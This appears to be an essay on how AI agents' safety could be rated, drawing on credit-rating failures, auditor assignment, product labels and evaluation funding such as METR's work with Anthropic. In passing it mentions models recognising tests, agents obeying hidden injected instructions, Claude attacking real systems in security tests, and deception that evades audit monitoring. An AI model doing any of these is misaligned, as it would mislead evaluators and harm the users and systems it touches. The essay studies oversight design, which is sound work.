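Choosing between versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer makes ten equally safe versions of an agent, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer releases the version with the highest score, its published score will on average be about 3 points above its true level, even though nobody has cheated.

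Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models directly on them. A rater can also use private questions to check a public test. If a model does much better on public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably trained it towards the public set. Private questions lose some of their value if a developer can submit many versions and keep the best result, so the rater should limit the number of attempts. Outsiders also can't check whether private questions are any good. New questions don't prevent evaluation awareness either, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

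Developers have a stronger incentive to train towards a single public grade than towards any one result in a structured disclosure. Different buyers care about different findings in a disclosure, so improving one of forty wins over only some of them. A grade focuses all buyers on one number, and because buyers tend to think in categories, crossing a grade boundary is especially valuable. In Los Angeles, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, or roughly $13,000 a year for an average restaurant. Moving from 89 to 90 was therefore worth a great deal to a restaurant, while moving from 90 to 100 didn't change the grade it displayed.

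If an A starts at 80, a developer whose agent scores 79 has a similar incentive to gain one more point in the easiest way, and little incentive to improve the agent further once it has the A. A rater could weaken this incentive by publishing exact scores beside the letter grades and replacing some of the tests in each round. Replacing tests would probably help more, because most investors ignored the exact ranks that Morningstar published beside its globes.

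## Why raters fail: credit ratings and their lessons for AI agents

A grade could still mislead even if developers and their models behaved honestly in every test, because the rater could set it too high. The best evidence on why raters do this comes from credit ratings. Rating agencies have graded debt for more than a century, and after they failed in the 2008 financial crisis, economists studied the possible causes in detail.

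### How home loans became AAA securities

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA is the safest grade and anything below BBB- is "junk". These two companies and Moody's issue most of the world's credit ratings.

Before the crisis, banks bought home loans by the thousand, pooled them, and sold securities that paid out of the borrowers' repayments. Some investors had the right to be paid before others. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of loans and the owners of the top security receive the first $80 million. The pool can lose 20% before they lose anything. If 10% of borrowers default and the bank recovers half of each defaulted loan, the pool loses only 5%. The top security therefore looks very safe even if many of the borrowers are risky.

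This works as long as borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce. If house prices fall nationwide, half the borrowers might default at about the same time. The pool then loses 25%, and the owners of the top security lose $5 million.

Banks also collected the riskier securities from many pools and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Raters gave most of each CDO a AAA rating as well. Suppose each of the riskier securities absorbs its pool's losses between 5% and 8%. They all pay in full if every pool loses 4%, but if every pool loses 8%, they are all worthless, and so is the AAA part of the CDO.

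According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007, whereas only six private-sector companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. More than 80% of AAA CDO securities eventually became junk.

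*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA securities backed directly by home loans had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That is too much for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, but much less than the downgrades suggest.

### Payment by the issuer

Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscribing to the raters' publications. In the early 1970s the raters began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, raters depend on customers who want high ratings.

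Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model the conflict in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In a simplified version of their argument, a rater gains a fee F by giving a grade that is too high. With probability p the public finds out, and the rater loses future business worth R. Inflating the grade pays if

F > p × R.

If inflating a rating earns an agency a $500,000 fee but getting caught would lose it $100 million in future business, inflating is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below 0.5%. In a boom, few borrowers default, so bad ratings are harder to spot. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict more rating inflation in booms, and also when more investors take ratings on trust.

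In 1974, S&P switched from charging investors for bond ratings to charging issuers, as Moody's already did. This allowed economists to test whether the source of payment affects the ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two companies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average. Afterward they rose, and the gap disappeared.

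S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where a higher expected fee or a weaker borrower made the conflict of interest stronger. If S&P had simply been correcting earlier strictness, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too. This is good evidence that payment influences ratings, although the study covers ordinary bonds and can't show how much of the mortgage disaster came from fees.

### Choosing the best of several ratings

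Issuers can get inflated ratings even from honest raters. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that an issuer can do this by seeing several ratings and publishing only the best.

Suppose an agent's true safety score is 70 and an A starts at 75. Each rater's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so one rater will give the agent an A about 16% of the time. If the developer asks three raters and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them gives an A is 0.84<sup>3</sup>, or about 60%, so the developer can publish an A about 40% of the time even if nobody lies.

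| Standard deviation of each rater's error | Chance of an A from one rater | From the best of three | From the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| 10 points | 31% | 67% | 19% |

Ratings shopping helps sellers most when raters disagree, so Skreta and Veldkamp expect the problem to be worse for complicated products. Publishing every rating would remove it. With errors of 5 points, a buyer who averaged all three scores would wrongly see an A only 4% of the time.

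The evidence that shopping caused the mortgage failures is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one company were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden the worse opinions. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Griffin and colleagues think the raters were catering to issuers by matching each other's more generous assumptions. If so, requiring a second rating would not have helped much.

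AI developers can already shop for a favorable public rating without paying a rater. For example, OpenAI could advertise its joint first place in FAR.AI's ranking and leave out its score of 65 from F5.

### Raters who overrode their own models

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) looked for inflated ratings at one leading rater. For 916 CDOs, they compared how much of each could be rated AAA under the rater's own model with how much the rater approved. Analysts often allowed more than the model did, and they made larger adjustments to the CDOs that did worse in the model.

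When analysts overruled the model, the CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more severe downgrades. Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, but if these analysts had known something it missed, the CDOs they favoured should have held up better than it predicted. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the rater's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

The model was also fragile. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows that small errors in estimating how often borrowers default, or how often they default together, affect a CDO much more than an ordinary bond. Even an honest rater could therefore have made terrible mistakes. It is hard to say how much of the failure came from bias and how much from a bad forecast of house prices. The two could reinforce each other, since a rater that earns money from an optimistic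 assumption has less reason to question it.

The Future of Life Institute's experts have a similar freedom to use their judgment when they grade AI companies, and they use it to discount policies that look good only on paper. A rater could keep that advantage by publishing the score from its formula, the adjustment and the reason for it. Readers would then notice if the adjustments nearly always raised the score.

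### Competition between raters

When issuers pay for their own ratings, they want high grades and can take their business elsewhere. Competition can therefore push raters to be lenient, even though it normally gives buyers a better product and Lizzeri's model suggested that it could make certifiers reveal everything they know.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. Where Fitch gained market share, corporate bond ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. This fits the theory that the two companies gave higher ratings to keep customers.

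Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Fitch may have grown fastest in industries with other characteristics that affected ratings. After adjusting for such differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

A rating agency paid by investors may improve the ratings of agencies paid by borrowers. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a borrower responded more closely to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small company paid by investors, began to cover that borrower. AI buyers may therefore gain more from adding one rater that developers don't pay than from adding several that developers pay.

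### Rules that gave ratings a second use

Governments also wrote ratings into law. From the 1970s, US regulators used ratings from approved agencies to set how much capital financial firms needed to absorb losses. Under the rules before the crisis, a bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities backed by such loans. The bank therefore had a reason to want the AAA rating even if it doubted that the rating was accurate.

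*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) separates this legal benefit from the information in a rating. The Canadian company DBRS was already rating bonds when the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved its ratings for use in regulation in 2003. After the approval, borrowers with better ratings from DBRS than from its competitors could borrow more cheaply. A rating one step better lowered the interest rate by 0.39 percentage points. Investors could already see DBRS's opinion, so they were presumably paying for its new legal status.

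Giving highly rated securities a legal advantage weakens the rater's reason to be accurate. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) finds that if this advantage is large enough, the rater does best to stop investigating and hand out high ratings. Issuers will still pay for them because investors want the legal benefit.

No major law yet exempts a company from a safety duty because its AI agent has an A rating. A government that required an A rating for public contracts would create the same demand for the rating, whether or not it was accurate.

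### Investors who looked beyond the rating

Some investors did not rely on ratings alone. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, Adelino (2009) studied the interest rates that investors demanded when they first bought mortgage securities. Among securities with the same rating below AAA, those with higher rates later did worse, so their buyers had noticed risks that the rating left out. Among AAA securities, the rates did not predict which would do worse.

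He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that during the boom, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on those from small ones, including among AAA securities. Prices of the large issuers' securities later fell further. Investors apparently suspected that raters were easier on their biggest customers, but evidently not strongly enough to avoid the losses.

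It makes sense for buyers to check a BBB more carefully than a AAA, because they already know a BBB carries some risk. But this also makes them least likely to catch errors in the top grade. If the invoice firm investigates only agents rated C, it will miss an unsafe agent rated A.

### Where credit ratings worked

Raters have a good record on ordinary corporate bonds. In S&P's long-run default studies, under 1% of AAA companies default within ten years, compared with roughly 3% to 4% of BBB companies and about half of those rated CCC or lower. Issuers paid for most of these ratings too, so a conflict of interest doesn't make a rating worthless, even if it pushes the grade up somewhat.

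The worst failures came in new and complicated products. Raters had decades of data on corporate bankruptcies, but little on how newer kinds of mortgage would perform if house prices fell nationally. They also depended more on each customer for mortgage deals. Thousands of companies issue bonds, most of them only occasionally, but a few large banks arranged mortgage deals repeatedly and could take their future business to another rater.

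### Are AI agents more like bonds or mortgage securities?

Agents are closer to mortgage securities in complexity, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools, permissions and instructions. Raters already disagree widely about models alone, which gives developers plenty of scope to shop for a favourable rating.

Agents are also hard to rate because they have short histories. A developer may replace the model within months, and a business customer can change the permissions in an afternoon. A company can change quickly too, but its bankruptcy is a clear event that anyone can compare with the earlier rating. An agent may leak a message without anyone noticing, so a rater could be wrong for years before its reputation suffered, which makes p small in the inequality above.

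A rater of the leading AI models would depend on the handful of companies that develop them, and losing one as a customer would hurt it badly. Many more companies build agents on those models, much as many companies issue bonds. A rater of finished agents could therefore risk offending most of its customers, provided that the model developers didn't also pay it.

Agents can also fail together. If 1,000 invoice agents run on the same model and an attacker finds a hidden instruction that works on it, all of them could be vulnerable at once. Grading each agent separately and assuming their failures are unrelated would repeat the mistake that raters made with home loans. An insurer would need to know which agents share a model as well as how each one scored.

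Developers can also tailor their models to get a better rating. A company can't easily redesign its whole business to raise its credit rating by one step, but a bank could swap loans in and out of a pool until just enough of it qualified as AAA. Similarly, an AI developer can retrain a model or choose among versions until one passes a known test.

Agents are much easier to test than CDOs, because outsiders can test them directly. Nobody in 2005 could cause a nationwide fall in house prices to see what would happen to a CDO, but a tester today can attack an agent with 10,000 hidden instructions at modest cost, and someone else can repeat the test. This works well for measuring resistance to hidden instructions. It works less well for finding rare misbehaviour in real use, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

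An overall safety grade for agents looks more like a mortgage rating than a corporate bond rating. A score for a single quality that several laboratories can measure repeatedly is closer to a bond rating, even without decades of data.

### Who pays for AI evaluation

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. They report that a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies now funds most organisations that assess AI. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check may start "rubber stamping" whatever those companies do.

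The biggest recent evaluation deal is close to the issuer-pays model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better but doesn't yet exist.

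Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest business user of Claude Code. Accenture therefore has good reason to want Claude to be safe, but a damaging report could hurt the business it has built partly on Claude. A reader of Accenture's findings could not tell which interest was stronger.

Security vendors that rate AI, such as Adversa AI and some of RiskRubric's testers, might gain from grades that are too low, because worried buyers want the protection that vendors sell, whereas bond raters gain from grades that are too high. A security vendor would also have a reason to give high grades to agents whose developers buy its services. It could reduce suspicion of either bias by letting an independent laboratory repeat its tests and by marking every agent whose developer is a customer.

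### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to avoid taking fees and is funded by donations. However, AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure and sell model use.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides which information falls into those categories.

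METR published its first results under this kind of access on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews and took no payment beyond free tokens.

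METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

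The result is therefore partly a disclosure and partly a judgment that outside readers must take on trust. It still draws on evidence the public has not seen, so Blackwell's theorem is not an argument against it.

There is some evidence that METR uses its freedom. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its risk report on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rater that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

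Outside scrutiny also helped uncover an incident before METR wrote anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model runs for cases in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests, and had reported three incidents. While gathering records to share with METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident.

METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to examine the company's next model, and that access is more valuable than a fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may soften their findings to keep a developer's cooperation.

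Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has social ties to AI companies that would be unacceptable in an accountant, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. The last point seems the most serious. Anthropic could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner, although ending it after a critical report would be embarrassing.

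None of this work produces a grade for a finished agent. The invoice firm can learn from it whether Anthropic's account of its own risks is believable, but not whether a particular agent will pay a forged invoice.

### Letting someone else pay

If users paid for ratings, raters would have customers who wanted accuracy, but copying makes this difficult. The email user won't pay $20 for a rating that someone will post online an hour later, and if everyone waits for someone else to buy it, the rater goes out of business. Subscriptions work better for detailed reports that large firms use privately, but those reports don't help the email user or the shop.

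Brundage and colleagues think having insurers pay the raters deserves particular attention, because it would reward accuracy. They also mention fees from business users, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence. But if an insurer's policy covers invoice fraud and not false tips to the police, the raters it pays will study invoice fraud.

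### Taking away the choice of rater

If a regulator assigned raters, developers couldn't shop for favorable ratings or threaten to leave a rater. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign raters to new mortgage securities and similar products, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

The strongest evidence for assigning auditors, rather than letting the companies they audit choose them, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors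 repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Repeated measurements may have been just as important, and they would be easier to arrange for AI agents than for chimney smoke.

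Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal in *Public vs Private Bodies* after comparing nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft and nuclear power. They suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to expertise and funding the system from both public money and industry fees. Government bodies would do the most sensitive tests. The study did not measure how well the nine systems worked, so it is better evidence of how governments organize audits than of how they should organize them.

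Assigning raters would be practical for a few dozen leading models but much harder for every company that builds an agent. Assigned raters might also have less reason to improve their methods if they were sure of getting work. Repeating tests on a small random sample could be a cheaper substitute.

A weaker rule could at least make ratings shopping visible. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the three big credit raters to charge for their initial reviews of mortgage deals even if the issuer then chose someone else. A similar rule could require AI developers to list every outside evaluation they commission, including any they end early.

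### Track records and lawsuits

Raters would have more to lose from an inaccurate grade if everyone could compare their old grades with what happened later. For AI agents, this comparison might require a very large sample. Suppose 2% of A-rated agents and 6% of C-rated agents have a serious incident each year. With 20 agents in each group, we would expect 0.4 incidents among the As and 1.2 among the Cs, far too few to judge the rater. With 1,000 in each group, we would expect 20 and 60. Raters could build a useful record sooner by predicting more common events, such as how often an agent will obey new hidden instructions in another laboratory's test.

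Legal liability penalizes bad grades more directly, but it can make raters timid rather than accurate. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, made it easier to sue credit raters. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that raters then gave corporate bonds lower ratings, issued more false warnings, and made less informative downgrades. Raters of AI agents could likewise protect themselves from lawsuits by giving nearly every agent a low grade.

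Raters may also refuse to take part. When Dodd-Frank exposed credit raters to liability for ratings quoted in official sales documents, the big three would not let issuers quote their ratings. The SEC required these documents to include ratings for some securities, so it had to suspend that requirement to keep the market open. A narrower rule could punish raters only for hiding conflicts of interest or knowingly misreporting results. Honest mistakes would then damage a rater's reputation but not bankrupt it.

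### Removing ratings from the rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and find other ways to judge risk. This addresses the problem that Kisgen and Strahan measured, because a high rating is worth less to an issuer if it brings no legal advantage.

Regulators who stop using ratings need a replacement, and it can be worse. In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) shows that the new method left insurers without a capital cushion against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers then kept more of their downgraded securities and bought more new ones that were risky.

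For AI agents, the problem is easier to avoid than to undo. A government buying an AI agent to process invoices could specify the tests the agent must pass and the permissions it may have, instead of asking for an A from an approved rater. Developers might train their agents to pass those tests, so the government would need to change them regularly.

### Regulating the rater

The European Union has taken a more modest approach to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. Its 2024 regulation, which applies from July 2026, requires ESG raters to get authorisation from the EU's financial markets regulator, disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They may not sell consulting from the same legal entity that issues the ratings. If they combine the three factors into one rating, they must disclose the weight of each.

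The regulation doesn't require raters to use the same method or forbid rated companies from paying them. Because it is new, there is little evidence yet whether it makes ratings more accurate. Most of its requirements would be cheap for raters of AI agents to meet. Separating consulting from rating would cost more, especially for the security vendors, whose ratings help sell their other services.

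## Reports that combine disclosure with a rating

A report can open with a summary rating and also publish the findings behind it. Many everyday products already carry reports like this, which follow four main designs.

| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard, with disclosure above it | Keeps out the worst products even if nobody reads anything | How to choose among products that pass | Singapore's security label for smart devices |
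| Profile of separate scores | A strength can't hide a weakness | The reader has to weigh the scores | Traffic-light labels on British food |
| Grade backed by the full evidence | Outsiders can check the grade | Most readers may stop at the grade | European crash-test stars and energy labels |
| Rating the reader can reweight | The result fits the reader's priorities | The reader has to know those priorities | The OECD's Better Life Index |

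### A minimum standard and what lies above it

Singapore introduced its cybersecurity label for internet-connected devices in 2020 because manufacturers did not readily publish how secure their devices were, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. The label has four levels. The Straits Times' *Four levels of rating* (2020) explains that Level 1 covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, while Level 2 also requires the manufacturer to design and test the product with security in mind. The agency told Cybersecurity Magazine that the first two levels are based on the manufacturer's own declaration. For Level 4, an approved laboratory must try to break into the device, according to the testing company UL.

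Most manufacturers seem to apply only for the lowest level. In slides from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2023), 82% of applications appear to be for Level 1 and 8% for Level 4. But routers made up 49% of the devices, and Singapore requires home routers to meet Level 1, so the law probably explains much of Level 1's share. The figures don't show whether labelled devices suffer fewer attacks.

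A single minimum grade suits AI agents badly, because a firm whose agent pays invoices needs more protection than a person whose agent drafts emails. Germany's MISSION KI standard, published in November 2025 for AI below the EU's high-risk threshold, sets the minimum according to the use. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the developer first decides whether the need for protection is high, moderate or low on each criterion, and then grades the system from A to D. Where the need is high, the system must earn an A. An agent with a B for human oversight could pass for drafting emails but fail for paying invoices. The standard's main weakness is that outside validation is optional, so developers may assess their own systems.

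Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, has discussed a "Loyal Agent" mark for agents that act in their users' interests. The organization's *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must actively advance its user's interests or only avoid harming the user. Some participants wanted the mark to have three tiers, while others wanted a clear pass or fail. They had not settled who would certify agents.

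*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) points out that AI providers generally don't accept a duty in their consumer terms to put the user's interests first, and the mark would address that gap. The email user might like to know that her agent won't recommend a bank in return for payment. The shop would learn much less, because an agent could be fully loyal to its user and still invent details to get her a discount.

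### Separate scores or one grade?

British food labels rate a product's fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt separately as red, amber or green. France's Nutri-Score combines nutritional qualities into one letter from A to E. *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque et al., 2021) compared four labels, including Nutri-Score and a traffic-light design, in 60 French supermarkets.

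Of the food labels tested, Nutri-Score worked best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%, but it did not reduce purchases of the least healthy ones. Overall, the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by only 2.5%. The labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. This is a good reason not to rely on a survey in which people say they like a new AI label as evidence that it will change what they choose.

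The experiment favoured Nutri-Score somewhat, because the researchers judged purchases by the same nutritional formula that produces its letter grades. Someone with high blood pressure might choose better with a label that has a separate light for salt. AI agents have no agreed formula, so the case for separate scores is stronger for them than for food.

The German engineering association VDE published a profile for AI products in 2022. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out rules for grading transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability from A to G. The rules keep the five grades separate. Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project, gives the example "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B".

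Averages can still hide a weakness within one of the five. The label converts A to G into 0 to 6, averages the answers to related questions and rounds the result. Five As and one F average 0.83, which rounds to 1, so the group gets a B. To limit this, Hauschke and Hildebrandt mark some questions as essential, and a G on any of those gives the whole group a G. If a product has several parts, such as two models, the worst part determines the answer.

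For agents, the more serious problem is that many questions are about documentation. A developer can get an A for protection against attacks by defining its measures and documenting them clearly with the product, even if its agent obeys one hidden instruction in ten.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose measuring agents' behaviour. Their profile has eight dimensions, including whether an agent truthfully reports what its tools returned and whether it sticks to the facts when a user pushes back. They want reports to present an "operational risk profile", with a range for each score and a list of known limitations, rather than a leaderboard. They also separate the agent's general profile from a check on each action, because a generally reliable agent can still make a bad payment. The proposal is sensible, but it still needs evidence that such a profile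 predicts failures in real use.

### Grades with the evidence attached

The crash-test programme Euro NCAP gives cars up to five stars and publishes the detailed results. A car must reach a minimum score in each of several areas to earn a given number of stars, so excellent brakes can't make up for a weak passenger compartment.

*Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) found that the risk of a fatal injury was about 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points. The star ratings therefore predict an outcome people care about, but the study doesn't show that publishing them made cars safer, since manufacturers might have improved their cars anyway. No rating of AI agents has yet been shown to predict such an outcome.

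The EU's energy label shows a rating from A to G and a code that buyers can scan to see the product's entry in a public database. In a 2019 EU survey, 79% of respondents said the label had influenced what they bought, although people can be wrong about why they chose a product.

The energy label also has a rule for keeping its grades informative. Appliances had improved so much that the old scale had stretched to A+++, so in 2021 the EU began moving products to a stricter scale on which the A class was almost empty. The law calls for another revision once 30% of the products sold in a category reach A, or 50% reach A or B. A rater that gives most AI models the same grade could adopt a similar rule.

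### Ratings that readers can adjust

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its Better Life Index in 2011. Users could say how much they cared about each of 11 topics, such as housing and health, and the website reordered the countries to match.

EuroSafeAI has since built something similar for AI models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of 18 models that draws on 19 public benchmarks. The index grades each model on four large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and readers can trace a grade to the benchmarks behind it.

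Readers can also switch from the average result to the worst case, which takes a model's lowest score on each question across several rewordings and simulated situations, averaged over all questions. Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower, so some models are much less consistent than others.

A slider controls how much a model's capability counts against it, on the theory that a more capable model can do more harm. If s is the safety score, c is capability and w is the weight the reader chooses, the result is

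score = s<sup>1−w</sup> × (100 − c)<sup>w</sup>.

Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 70 for capability, and another scores 60 for safety and 30 for capability. With the slider w at 0, the first model leads by 80 to 60. With w at 0.5, the second leads by 65 to 49. A reader who saw only one of these rankings could not tell how much it depended on the setting of w.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and nobody tested whether the participants understood the score as well as they said. Still, their answers suggest that making a rating adjustable doesn't stop people from reading too much into it.

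### When a rating should lapse

A crash-test rating stays useful for years because a car changes little after it leaves the factory. Even so, the Fiat Punto's rating fell from five stars in 2005 to zero when Euro NCAP retested it in 2017, mainly because the tests had become stricter. Singapore's device label is valid only while the manufacturer provides security updates, for up to three years.

An agent's capabilities can change quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to email or payments. The agent can then do far more damage, even though its code hasn't changed. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for certifying agents separately for each task, so that permission to compare products would not extend to paying for them.

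Several proposals tie a certificate to an exact configuration. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), any change to the agent's code or model voids the certificate, and no other agent can use it. A pilot study did not test these design requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for model developers to announce material changes so that others know when to check an agent again.

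The tests behind a rating can also change. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) examined a safety leaderboard for AI models that control robots. After the leaderboard's operators revised their scoring program, 26 of the 30 entries still had scores from the old version. A rating should therefore give the version of the test as well as the version of the agent.

The following rule would cover these cases.

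| Event | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| 90 days pass | It expires. |
| The developer changes the model, instructions or safeguards, or anyone adds a tool or permission | The rater suspends it until the agent passes a retest. |
| The user removes a permission | It usually remains valid. |
| The agent causes a serious incident that the tests should have predicted | The rater suspends it and investigates. |
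| The rater revises its tests | The old result keeps its test version and leaves the current ranking. |

The 90-day period is a judgement based on how often developers replace their models. The second line is the hardest to apply. If a developer updates its agent every two weeks and a full retest takes a month, the agent will never have a valid rating. Brundage and colleagues favour certificates that lapse when their stated conditions change, but acknowledge that experts don't yet agree on how large a change must be to count.

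Qi and colleagues recommend retesting an agent after every change to its model, memory rules or tools by replaying past incidents and known attacks. The retest needs enough runs to detect a problem. If the share of hidden instructions the agent obeys rises from 4% to 8%, comparing 500 runs before the change with 500 after will detect the rise about three times in four. With 100 runs each, the comparison will detect it only about one time in five.

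### How much testing stands behind a grade

Two agents can have the same measured failure rate even if one was tested far more than the other. An agent that obeyed 2 of 50 hidden instructions and one that obeyed 80 of 2,000 both failed 4% of the time, but the first agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, and the second's from 3.2% to 5.0%.

A report could show the rate, the number of runs and the range together, and base any grade on the worse end of the range. The first agent would then get the grade for a 13% rate, and the second would get the grade for a 5% rate. Developers would have a reason to pay for more testing, and a lucky result on a small test would do little to improve their grade.

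Perfect results need the same treatment. If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. No failures in 50 runs is consistent with a rate of 6%, while no failures in 3,000 runs suggests a rate below 0.1%.

These ranges account only for chance variation, not for an agent that recognises the test or a test that poorly resembles real work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks can rank the same agents in contradictory orders, which extra runs on one benchmark would not reveal. RiskRubric's planned confidence index, which counts contributing testers, would help a little.

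Readers also need to know how deeply the testers looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between the company's documents and what it does | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
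| 3. High | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

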